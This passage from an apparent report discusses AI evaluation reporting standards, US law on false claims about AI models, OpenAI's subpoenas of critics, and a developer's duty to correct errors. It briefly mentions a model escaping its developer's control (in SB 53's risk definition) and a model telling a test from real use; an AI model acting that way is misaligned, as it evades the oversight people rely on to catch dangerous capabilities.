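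A list of known cases will miss the mistakes that only a developer can see, so it can't show how often developers are wrong. Mathematicians and biologists who doubt a lab's discovery would need the lab's prompts and its model's full output to check it. The Mount Sinai team released both for its ChatGPT Health study.

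## Reporting standards for authors and developers

Several of the disputes described so far depended on a detail that one side knew but hadn't stated, such as the harness, the number of attempts or the exact version of the model. A reporting standard establishes which details authors should state before anyone has a reason to leave them out. Researchers have written such standards for academic papers, developers' safety reports and conference submissions, but the main ones are voluntary or still proposals.

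### What VERSIO-AI asks of authors

Gringras and Salahshoor published VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist, with their audit of outdated models. They intend it for any paper that tests a named model on a practical task. Version 1.2 is a draft open for public comment. It will bind authors only if journals, conferences or funders require it, and Gringras and Salahshoor name none that do.

An abstract might conclude, "Large language models show promise as mathematics tutors." A school can't tell from this which product to try or how well it would work. The table applies the checklist to an invented study with that conclusion.

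| Item | What the authors must state | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact model version, as the provider names it | gpt-5.4-mini |
| 2 | The provider and the means of access | OpenAI, through its programming interface |
| 3 | The test dates | 4–8 May 2026 |
| 4 | The model's rank in its family, and why they chose it | A cheaper model that schools could afford |
| 5 | Whether the claim concerns the best AI, the AI people use, or one tier of model | The AI that schools could use |
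| 6 | What they compared the model with | Twelve mathematics teachers |
| 7 | Whether reasoning was on | On |
| 8 | How much reasoning the model could do | Low setting |
| 9 | Tools and search | None |
| 10 | The harness and the number of turns | No special harness; one reply to each mistake |
| 11 | The prompting method | One fixed instruction, without examples |
| 12 | Sampling settings, which control how much answers vary, and the number of runs | Default settings; three runs on each of 200 algebra mistakes |
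| 13 | A conclusion that fits the evidence, with suitable caveats | About hints, not about how much pupils learn |

The authors could then write this in their abstract instead:

> In May 2026, gpt-5.4-mini gave acceptable hints on pupils' algebra mistakes in 74% of 600 attempts, using low reasoning and no tools, compared with 86% for twelve mathematics teachers.

A head teacher can now see that about one hint in four was unacceptable, and might decide to use the model only where a teacher can check its hints. The school can also ask a software company whether its product uses the same model and setting. If OpenAI thinks the result is wrong, it knows what to re-run. The sentence still doesn't show whether pupils would learn more, but it no longer suggests that they would.

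Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails any of three items: the model version (1), the kind of claim (5) and, where it applies, the reasoning setting (7). They estimate that authors could cover all three in about two sentences. The separate specification for VERSIO-AI bases its rule on the model version and the test date instead, and they acknowledge they haven't reconciled the two rules.

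Editors should also require the date, since it adds only a few words. Item 5 is harder to enforce because it requires judgement. A paper on gpt-5.4-mini meets it when claiming to describe a model that people use, but not when claiming to describe the frontier of AI. Gringras and Salahshoor expect to revise this item after the comment period.

VERSIO-AI's developers also argue that existing guidelines cover clinical trials, prediction models and diagnostic tools but miss the most common kind of study, a simple test of a named model. The gap is smaller for medical chatbots. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* sets out a standard called CHART, whose 12 items and 39 subitems include the model's identity, the prompts and how researchers put their questions. Its developers consulted 531 people, held consensus meetings with 48 of them and tested the checklist. VERSIO-AI has had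 no comparable process. Its developers would prefer other guidelines to absorb its items, which would spare researchers from completing two forms.

Few papers would meet the standard today. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of a quarter of the papers in their audit, and 1.18% of those reported every applicable setting. The share was 2.42% in coding, 1.28% in medicine, and zero among the 705 education papers. The overall share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. Authors tend to report the familiar details and omit the newer ones. In the earlier review of 159 papers from leading medical journals, 96.9% gave the model version, about half gave the exact prompt, and 6.3% reported whether the model could search the web.

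Medicine has more reporting guidelines than the other fields but did worse than coding. This is a reason to doubt that publishing another guideline will change much unless editors enforce it. It isn't a fair test of whether guidelines work, though, because most of medicine's guidelines concern other kinds of study.

### From a score to a conclusion

The improved sentence is about hints, and the original was about tutoring. The Stanford brief by Salaudeen and colleagues offers a way to judge whether evidence about hints supports a claim about tutoring. The first step is to decide whether the claim concerns a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, such as the share of acceptable hints, or a *construct*, which can't, such as being a good tutor. The second step is to state the claim in full, and the third is to check it against the evidence.

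The brief suggests five questions for the third step. They reveal several gaps in the evidence that gpt-5.4-mini is a good tutor:

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases? It covers algebra mistakes and nothing else.
- Criterion validity: do the scores agree with an accepted measure? Nobody compared them with one.
- Construct validity: does the test measure the intended ability? The markers may have rewarded clear writing.
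- External validity: would the result hold in other settings? Real pupils answer back, and this test stopped after one reply.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the result? The hints may work less well for pupils who are still learning English.

Authors can close a gap with another study or narrow the claim. The method relies on judgement, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of a science benchmark subjective, so it won't make a developer and its critics agree. But it does focus their argument on a specific gap, which is easier to settle than whether a model "can tutor".

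The brief is nonbinding advice to policymakers. Its main recommendation is to require developers to state which capability claims their tests support, and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims, before anyone deploys their AI systems in a critical area such as healthcare.

### What STREAM asks of developers

In the safety reports described in the previous section, developers concluded that their models weren't dangerous but didn't explain how the tests supported that conclusion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what such reports should contain. They work at METR, Stanford, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and SecureBio, a nonprofit that designs biosecurity tests, and they consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies. The voluntary standard covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but not hostile testing or studies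 of how much a model helps people.

| Part of the report | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test concerns, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods for getting the best performance |
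| Results | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human experts were, how they scored and how their test differed, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, near-term predictions, the time allowed for review before launch, and any notable disagreements |

One of OpenAI's results shows why such details matter. Its report on o3 gave the model 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as the older o1, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains that OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1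 scored 35%, so OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show a difference between them.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer version, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so OpenAI hadn't ignored a known standard. But OpenAI could have added a sentence on what the easier format might hide, to warn readers not to treat the two models as equally capable.

Reed and colleagues checked the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the criteria in STREAM. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but no single test came close. The best-described Gemini test at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-described Claude test 11 of 23. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have disproved the company's conclusion.

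All three companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison gives a baseline rather than a rate of compliance. Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports, and other developers' reports were probably worse. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which gave them an interest in finding it useful, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

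Reed and colleagues' own example shows how easily a comparison can mislead. They added published human scores for Gemini's six tests, and Gemini scored higher than experts on three and roughly the same on the others. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini did. Reed and colleagues disclose this under their chart, as STREAM requires.

Outside evaluators have gone further than developers in one respect, by binding themselves to a standard. SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, a standard for independent and transparent assessments that it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio says it follows the standard's principles in every model assessment, and it has published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI. This is a real commitment, though an organisation that helps write a standard is more likely than others to find it convenient.

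Developers as a group have become less open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on what they disclose, and Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall in its average from 58 to 40. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of 9 points in a weighted average for flagship developers, so part of the larger fall may reflect which companies the Index counted. The paper also reports that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

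### A conference rule for safety claims

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, require evidence that others can check whenever a paper claims that a frontier model is safe enough. The proposal is a position paper, not conference policy, and it would apply only to people who submit papers.

The proposal distinguishes a score from a safety claim. "The model refused 94% of these prompts" is a measurement. It becomes a safety claim when authors use it to argue that the model is safe to release or that its safeguards are adequate. The proposal names five types of claim and the material reviewers need for each.

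| Type of claim | Example | Material needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the judging procedure, the model version and the scoring rules |
| Improvement through training | A training method cuts toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the test code and the original model |
| Hostile testing | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the danger threshold | The test procedure, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the tests |
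| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to bypass its safeguards | The attempts, the written principles behind the model's training, the scoring guide and the model version |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and methods, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria |

Authors would list every safety claim in their paper and choose one of three levels of disclosure for it. Public disclosure would be the default. If publication would create a serious risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the public would get a summary and the reasons for the redactions. If even confidential review is impossible, authors could mention the claim as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. Reviewers could challenge the choice of level.

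This last rule is the best part of the proposal, because a company could keep its evidence secret only if it also gave up the conclusion based on that evidence.

The rule's main weakness is its limited reach. Developers usually announce that a model is safe through a system card, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that system cards cite NeurIPS research and that governments increasingly draw on published papers. They add that NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, which other leading AI conferences later adopted. The rule could therefore raise expectations beyond the conference, but a developer that disliked it could publish elsewhere.

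### Whether a checklist improves the science

Authors can complete every item in a reporting standard and still run a bad test. A researcher who describes a clumsy prompt has met Item 11 of VERSIO-AI. Gringras and Salahshoor admit that their audit recorded whether authors described their prompting but did not judge its quality, and McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers only how tests are reported, not how good they are. A completed form could even make a weak study seem more credible than it should.

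The better reason to use checklists is that they let other people look for faults, as the Macquarie group did with the Mount Sinai team's published prompts. But someone has to compare the completed checklist with the paper. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals ask referees whether the reported configuration supports the scope of the conclusion. Outsiders can also record omissions without anyone's cooperation. In its Evaluation Cards database, described earlier, the EvalEval Coalition leaves a cell empty when a developer hasn't published a score and treats each missing detail as a claim that nobody has made.

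Some requirements are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, such as stating before testing which result would disprove the developer's safety conclusion. The developer then risks the model producing that result. This is one of the criteria that none of the three reports met, and it should count for more than the number of criteria a developer meets.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Publishing full details of how a model was tested for weapons capabilities could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out the dangerous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The reviewer should state which parts it examined and whether they supported the developer's conclusion, because readers would learn little from knowing only that an institute had seen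 the material.

Developers can often remove a few hazardous words from a test question and publish the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that developers print one example question with the hazardous part, such as the name of the virus, blacked out, and that they describe their methods in full when the benchmark is public. A single example would reveal little of a private test to future models, but it would show readers whether the test asks for textbook facts or for help with a failed experiment. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave no example from its private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell which kind of question it contained.

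Trade secrets may justify withholding a developer's elicitation methods, which could be useful to a rival, but almost never the number of questions, the number of runs or the markers' qualifications. Canada's AI Safety Institute lists the purposes of disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED. Disclosure should give readers enough to interpret a result, use it in decisions about deployment and judge the test's quality, and should let other evaluators repeat the test where feasible. A redaction that only stops others repeating the test is easier to defend than one that leaves readers unable to interpret the score.

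Confidential review also depends on reviewers being free to disagree in public, which the contracts described earlier often limited. Even fairly open developers leave much that outsiders can't check. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that two outside institutes also evaluated the model. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety results.

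### Who bears the cost

Filling in a checklist takes little effort for researchers who kept good notes, but testing current models is expensive, especially with high reasoning settings, long tasks and repeated runs. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that academics without a budget for this may keep testing older models on free accounts and leave work on the best models to a few rich groups with close ties to industry.

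VERSIO-AI doesn't require researchers to test the best model, so a small group can comply using a cheap one if it says so and limits its claim accordingly. The NeurIPS proposal would be harder on small groups because it covers any model tested for abilities such as hacking or help with weapons, as well as all models above a certain amount of training compute. A university team testing a small open model for such abilities could therefore have to prepare material for a confidential panel. The conference could reduce this burden by providing the secure review itself.

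Gringras and Salahshoor propose that public funders, such as the US National Institutes of Health and UK Research and Innovation, pay for access to current models in their grants. They also mention developer subsidies as a possibility. Funder money is safer because free credits from a company can put pressure on researchers. It wouldn't help researchers without grants, though, and the company could still close a researcher's account.

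Gringras and Salahshoor haven't estimated how much funded access would narrow the gap between published studies and current models. A funder could measure this by offering access to a random half of its grant holders and comparing which models each half tests.

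## What the law says about false claims and their correction

Reporting standards are mostly voluntary, but some false statements about AI models are illegal. US law, which governs most of the leading developers, restricts what companies say about their own models. It rarely requires them to correct what others say about them, and it makes it difficult for them to sue critics.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

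California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, may not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework.

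The Act limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The Act therefore covers a company's claim that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but not an inflated mathematics score. It applies to claims that exaggerate danger as well as to those that falsely reassure.

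A false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company gives its model one attempt at each hacking task, gets a low score and sincerely announces that the model is harmless. If the company knew that several attempts usually produce much higher scores, a court could find the statement honest but unreasonable. If the model is in fact harmless, the company's conclusion is true even if the evidence for it was bad, but the company might still have misled people about its tests.

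Only California's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one can break the rule without facing this penalty. Legislators added the good-faith exemption and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

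An objection raised in an online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that companies will avoid discussing catastrophic risk because silence is safer than a statement someone might call misleading. That could well happen in interviews and blog posts. But large developers can't stay silent altogether, because they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

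New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version prohibited only knowing falsehoods in documents the Act required, according to the National Law Review. Legislators amended the Act in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a broader rule close to California's, which covers any materially false or misleading statement a frontier developer makes about catastrophic risk.

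### Workado's 98.3% accuracy claim

Ordinary performance claims fall under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and treats a claim as deceptive if the company lacked adequate evidence when making it.

The FTC applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, a small company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it to distinguish research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, on which Workado had run no tests.

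The students had also published results for everyday writing. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC then made a loose capability claim of its own. Its press release called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, which leaves out how it handled human writing. If the mixture was half human and half AI, and both figures came from the same test, the model must have judged about 96% of the human texts correctly:

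(53.2% + 95.8%) ÷ 2 = 74.5%

A coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of the human writers as using AI, whereas this model would have flagged about one in 24. Workado's claim was still badly wrong, and the tool was little help to a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would be detected. But the difference between the tool and a coin toss would matter a great deal to a student facing a false accusation of cheating.

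Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the order, it may advertise the effectiveness of its detection products only if it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) adds that this evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and that Workado must post a description of it within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. A company that breaks such an order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

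The order binds only Workado, but its reasoning could apply to a frontier developer that advertises one configuration of a model using another's score. A company that sells a model for hospital use based on its answers to exam questions has much the same problem as Workado. OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 would be a harder case because nobody could yet buy the model. The FTC would have to show that the announcement misled customers in a way that mattered to them.

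Consumer law and SB 53 also differ on claims made without evidence. A company breaks the FTC's rule by advertising a number it can't support, even if the number later proves right. SB 53 prohibits false and misleading statements but has no separate rule against unsupported ones.

### Investors and other people's mistakes

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares (Fortune, 2026). Once the shares are listed, investors may buy or sell because of a study reporting that a company's model is failing, or one that overrates it.

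Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements of important facts. It also prohibits half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that saying nothing at all does not breach the rule's ban on misleading statements. A company therefore generally has no duty to correct what academics, journalists or financial analysts say about it.

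A company can acquire a duty to correct someone else's statement by making the statement its own. It might *adopt* the statement, for example by sending investors a flattering article as if it were reliable, or become *entangled* with it by helping to write it. In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* (1980), a company had corrected facts in analysts' draft reports but declined to comment on their profit forecasts. A federal appeals court found no duty to correct the forecasts, but warned that a company could involve itself so deeply in forecasts that they became attributable to it.

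This rule could discourage useful corrections. A developer that checks an outsider's draft and fixes one error may worry that investors will blame it for the errors it left in. OpenAI's comments on the METR and Redwood report about the Hugging Face incident led to changes in emphasis and tone as well as facts. If OpenAI later promoted such a report to investors, the investors would have a better argument that it stood behind the conclusions. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to say nothing about outside research. It would be better for the developer to state exactly which facts it had checked and that it took no position on the rest.

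If a listed company does reply, it has to avoid half-truths. For example, it might announce that its newest model succeeds on a task that a critical study said AI couldn't do, while knowing that the version it sells still fails. That announcement could mislead investors even if every word is true. If the company includes a test score in its share offering documents, the score also counts as the company's own statement, even if someone else ran the test.

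### What drug makers may correct

Drug companies also face false claims about their products, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted a detailed policy on how they may respond. The FDA issued the draft, *Addressing Misinformation About Medical Devices and Prescription Drugs*, in July 2024, and it is neither final nor in effect, according to the agency's page for it. It leaves companies free to ignore misinformation. If they respond online to a false claim by someone independent of the company, and meet certain conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce some of its usual rules on drug promotion. A company could, for instance, correct one false statement without listing all of the drug's side effects.

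The company must identify the false statement and at least one place where it appeared. Its reply must be accurate, scientifically sound and limited to the point in dispute. It must also give the date, say that it comes from the product's maker, and tell readers how to get the official labelling.

The reply can't leave out awkward facts that bear on the answer. In one of the FDA's examples, someone falsely claims that a company is hiding deaths from a particular side effect. The company may say it has received no reports of such deaths, but the FDA considers it material that the drug's labelling already warns about the side effect.

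The policy covers false claims about a whole class of drugs, such as "statins cause earlobe enlargement". It excludes opinions and accounts of one patient's experience, such as an influencer saying a drug didn't clear his acne, unless they rest on a false factual claim. A company can therefore use the policy to answer someone who calls a drug a terrible choice based on the false claim that it contains tissue from corpses.

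In another example, a video cites a real study to claim that a drug is lethal to humans, but the only deaths were among rats given more than 40 times the maximum human dose. The study is sound, but the video misapplies it to a different situation. Someone who cites a 2023 model's failures as proof that current AI can't do a task makes the same kind of mistake.

An AI developer could meet most of these conditions voluntarily. OpenAI's reply to the ChatGPT Health study, as Kucharski quoted it, would have met some of them but fallen short on soundness and completeness, because it gave neither the model version nor the accuracy of the final advice.

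The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. The FDA offers drug companies relief from strict rules on promotion, but AI developers face no such rules and can already reply as they like. Drug companies can also point readers to labelling that the FDA has reviewed. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a system card, which the developer writes itself. A drug keeps the same active ingredient under the same name, but an AI product's model may change while its name stays the same, so a correction about AI also needs to state the model version and test date.

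The draft also excludes companies' corrections of their own false statements. An AI policy copied from it would help developers answer critics but would not address the developers' own mistaken announcements.

### Suing a critic

A company that sues a critic for defamation in the United States must show that the critic made a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation. A well-known company will usually count as a public figure, and public figures must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that the critic knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it and published it anyway. The Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. Carelessness isn't enough, so a researcher who forgets to turn on a model's reasoning setting has not acted with actual malice.

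Product disparagement, also called trade libel, concerns false statements about the quality of goods. The company generally has to prove that the statement cost it money and that the critic knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which the law calls actual malice. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), Bose sued over a magazine's review of its loudspeaker. The reviewer had written that the sound of instruments tended to wander "about the room", when he had heard it move along the wall between the speakers. The trial court ruled for Bose, but the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because an inaccurate description of what a tester perceived did not prove actual malice. A tester who describes a chatbot's behaviour clumsily would have a similar defence.

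Courts can also treat a scientific conclusion as an opinion. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that associated its treatment for premature babies with more deaths than a competitor's. The competitor had sponsored the research. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that conclusions on an unsettled scientific question are not grounds for a false-advertising claim if the authors describe their data and methods accurately and haven't faked the data. It left the dispute to other scientists. The decision isn't binding nationwide, but it gives researchers another reason to report a model's full configuration. A conclusion such as "this model isn't ready for patients" is easier to defend if the paper accurately describes the model and how it was tested.

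The same law applies to companies that criticize researchers. "Their sample was too small" is an argument about method, while "they concealed a conflict of interest" is an allegation of fact that could be defamatory if false.

Even a hopeless lawsuit can ruin a critic who can't afford a lawyer. Many states therefore have laws against *SLAPPs*, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. California's law lets people sued over speech on a public issue ask the court to throw out the claim early. The company suing must then show it has a real chance of winning. If it fails, it normally has to pay the critic's legal fees. Protection in other states varies. California's law also exempts some advertising disputes between competitors, so a rival's marketing gets less protection than an academic's paper.

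### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can put legal pressure on critics without suing them. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It did so during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who had challenged its change into a for-profit company.

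One was Encode, an AI safety group that supported SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and, personally, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin accused the company of intimidation. According to a news account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI used the subpoena to Encode to ask about Musk's role in founding the group and its communications with him and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no documents on either subject existed.

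Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had become part of the case by siding with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors or other interests were behind its critics, and that it was normal for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to align the bill with other standards.

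Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes broader demands. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to, and wanted every message and document related to OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon had said that the group appeared "suddenly" around the time of Musk's lawsuit, and that this raised "transparency questions". Johnston answered that the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if asked. He later reported that insurers had refused to cover the group because of the publicity.

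OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding groups that supported his side of the case. It is much harder to see why the company needed a list of the congressional offices that Johnston's group had contacted. A narrower request about money and contact with Musk would have answered the question Kwon said he was asking. The breadth of the request makes the charge of intimidation more plausible, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI intended.

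These subpoenas concerned lobbying and OpenAI's restructuring, not research on its models. But evaluators also talk to former employees and legislators, so they could face similar subpoenas. Anti-SLAPP laws offer limited help, because they let people challenge legal claims brought against them, and a subpoena to someone outside the lawsuit is not a claim. The recipient can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the subpoena, but that also takes a lawyer.

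SB 53 gives some protection to critics inside a company. If an employee who works on critical safety risks reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company, a frontier developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients, so this part of the Act would not cover an OpenAI employee who told only METR.

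### Claims that fall outside these rules

The law mostly doesn't cover honest mistakes by outsiders, whether they underrate or overrate AI. If a team carelessly tests an old model and concludes that "AI can't diagnose patients", it isn't selling anything, has shown no malice, and hasn't named a company that could sue.

The same goes for a developer that knows about either mistake and says nothing, unless it has adopted the claim as its own. It could stay silent for years about a false paper that makes its model look good, as long as it didn't use the paper to sell the model or mislead investors.

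Some of a developer's own statements are also hard to fit under any of these rules. Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems credited GPT-5 with a scientific achievement, but it did not concern catastrophic risk or promise customers a particular level of performance. The FTC might still call such a post advertising, and investors might have a claim if it raised a listed company's share price, but neither argument would be easy to win.

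A company can also understate what its model can do. Suppose a developer tells legislators that its model can't replace office workers, while its own tests suggest it can. SB 53 doesn't apply, because losing a job isn't a catastrophic risk under the Act. Customers would have little to complain about if the product was better than they expected. Unless the developer was under oath or misled investors, the office workers would have the most reason to object, and none of these laws gives them a claim.

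## Arguments for and against a duty to correct

A developer that leaves a false claim uncorrected can wrong the people who rely on it, even if it breaks no law. The dispute is therefore about whether a developer with good evidence that a published claim about its model is seriously wrong has a moral duty to publish that evidence, whether the error makes the model look better or worse than it is.

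### What the developer knows

One argument for the duty has two premises. The first is that a developer can often check what nobody else can, because it may still have the retired snapshot and the records of how its product ran. The second is that anyone who can prevent harm to others with little sacrifice ought to do so.

The weak point of this argument is the cost of checking so many papers. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 52 medical publications on generative language models in the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026, or about 26 a day. Across the whole period, 2,070 named ChatGPT or GPT-3.5. Re-running all of those studies would be expensive for OpenAI, and medicine is only one field. The argument supports a narrower duty to correct errors the developer already knows about and to check the claims that many people are likely to act on.

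The developer isn't always in the best position to check a paper either. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University combined the results of 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' learning. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis, according to Government Technology. Finding those discrepancies required no inside knowledge from OpenAI.

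### Whom the errors mislead

A second argument is that a clinician or policy adviser who reads a class-level claim and takes it at face value might reject a useful tool or fail to prepare for a capable one.

Errors that make a model look better spread just as widely. Wang and Fan suggested that governments could adopt policies to promote ChatGPT in education. Jacobs reports in *A major study claiming ChatGPT improves student learning has been retracted* that their paper drew almost half a million readers and more than 500 citations.

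A sceptic can answer that nobody has counted the decisions such papers changed. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't trace any, and a citation doesn't show that a paper influenced a purchase or a law. This does limit the argument, but a developer that knows a claim is false doesn't need to know how many people it has harmed before correcting it. The more practical difficulty is that, as Jacobs notes, people who cited or shared the paper may never see the retraction. A correction is most useful in the first weeks, before the claim has spread.

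### Christiano's argument from risk

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a broader reason for accuracy in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was defending the publication of test results by ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. Some people in AI safety feared that showing what models could do would attract investment and leave less time to make AI safe. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

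1. People who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A developer may guard a model too loosely, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Lawmakers respond largely to the dangerous capabilities they know about.
2. Accurate information also speeds up AI, since investors may spend more and researchers learn what to improve.
3. The speed-up is small by comparison. The people pushing hardest already know what models can do, and extra money brings them diminishing returns. Published results mainly inform outsiders.
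4. Some of the lost time comes back, because early investment uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later.

He put rough numbers on the fourth step. Suppose that better AI agents bring powerful AI one day closer now, that progress slows by half a day later, and that a day later is worth twice as much because people will then understand the danger better:

−1 + (2 × 0.5) = 0

On those guesses, the acceleration does no net harm. Christiano was open to a returned time anywhere from 0 to 0.9 of a day, which would put the result between −1 and +0.8. His overall guess, which he called wild, was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

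The replies to Christiano's post attacked different parts of his argument. He had also argued that agents built from language models are a comparatively safe kind of AI, since people can read their intermediate steps. One critic expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks instead, which would make them much harder to audit. The critic still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano answered that his case for sharing didn't depend on agents being safe.

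Another objection was that people learn to build better agents from early work on them, so that work may speed up later progress too. Another reader pointed out that step four assumes the next big advance won't itself be catastrophic. Others worried that a detailed evaluation might reveal a much better way to build agents, or that labs would compete for the top score on a test of dangerous abilities. One suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. Lawmakers would then learn what AI can do, but nobody could use the results to correct a claim about a particular model.

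The first three steps hold up better than the fourth, which relied on investment in agents being low. That was plausible in 2023, but it is hard to believe now, because OpenAI can set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematics problem.

Christiano was also writing about what an outside evaluator should publish. Applied to developers, his argument most strongly supports correcting claims that understate dangerous abilities, which developers may prefer to leave alone. It gives much less support to rebutting a study of how well a company's model writes marketing copy.

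### How true corrections can mislead

The main argument against giving developers this role is that they have a stake in how their models are judged. The usual answer is that evidence doesn't become false because a company supplies it. Anyone could have shown that Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible, and the demonstration would have been just as valid coming from Anthropic.

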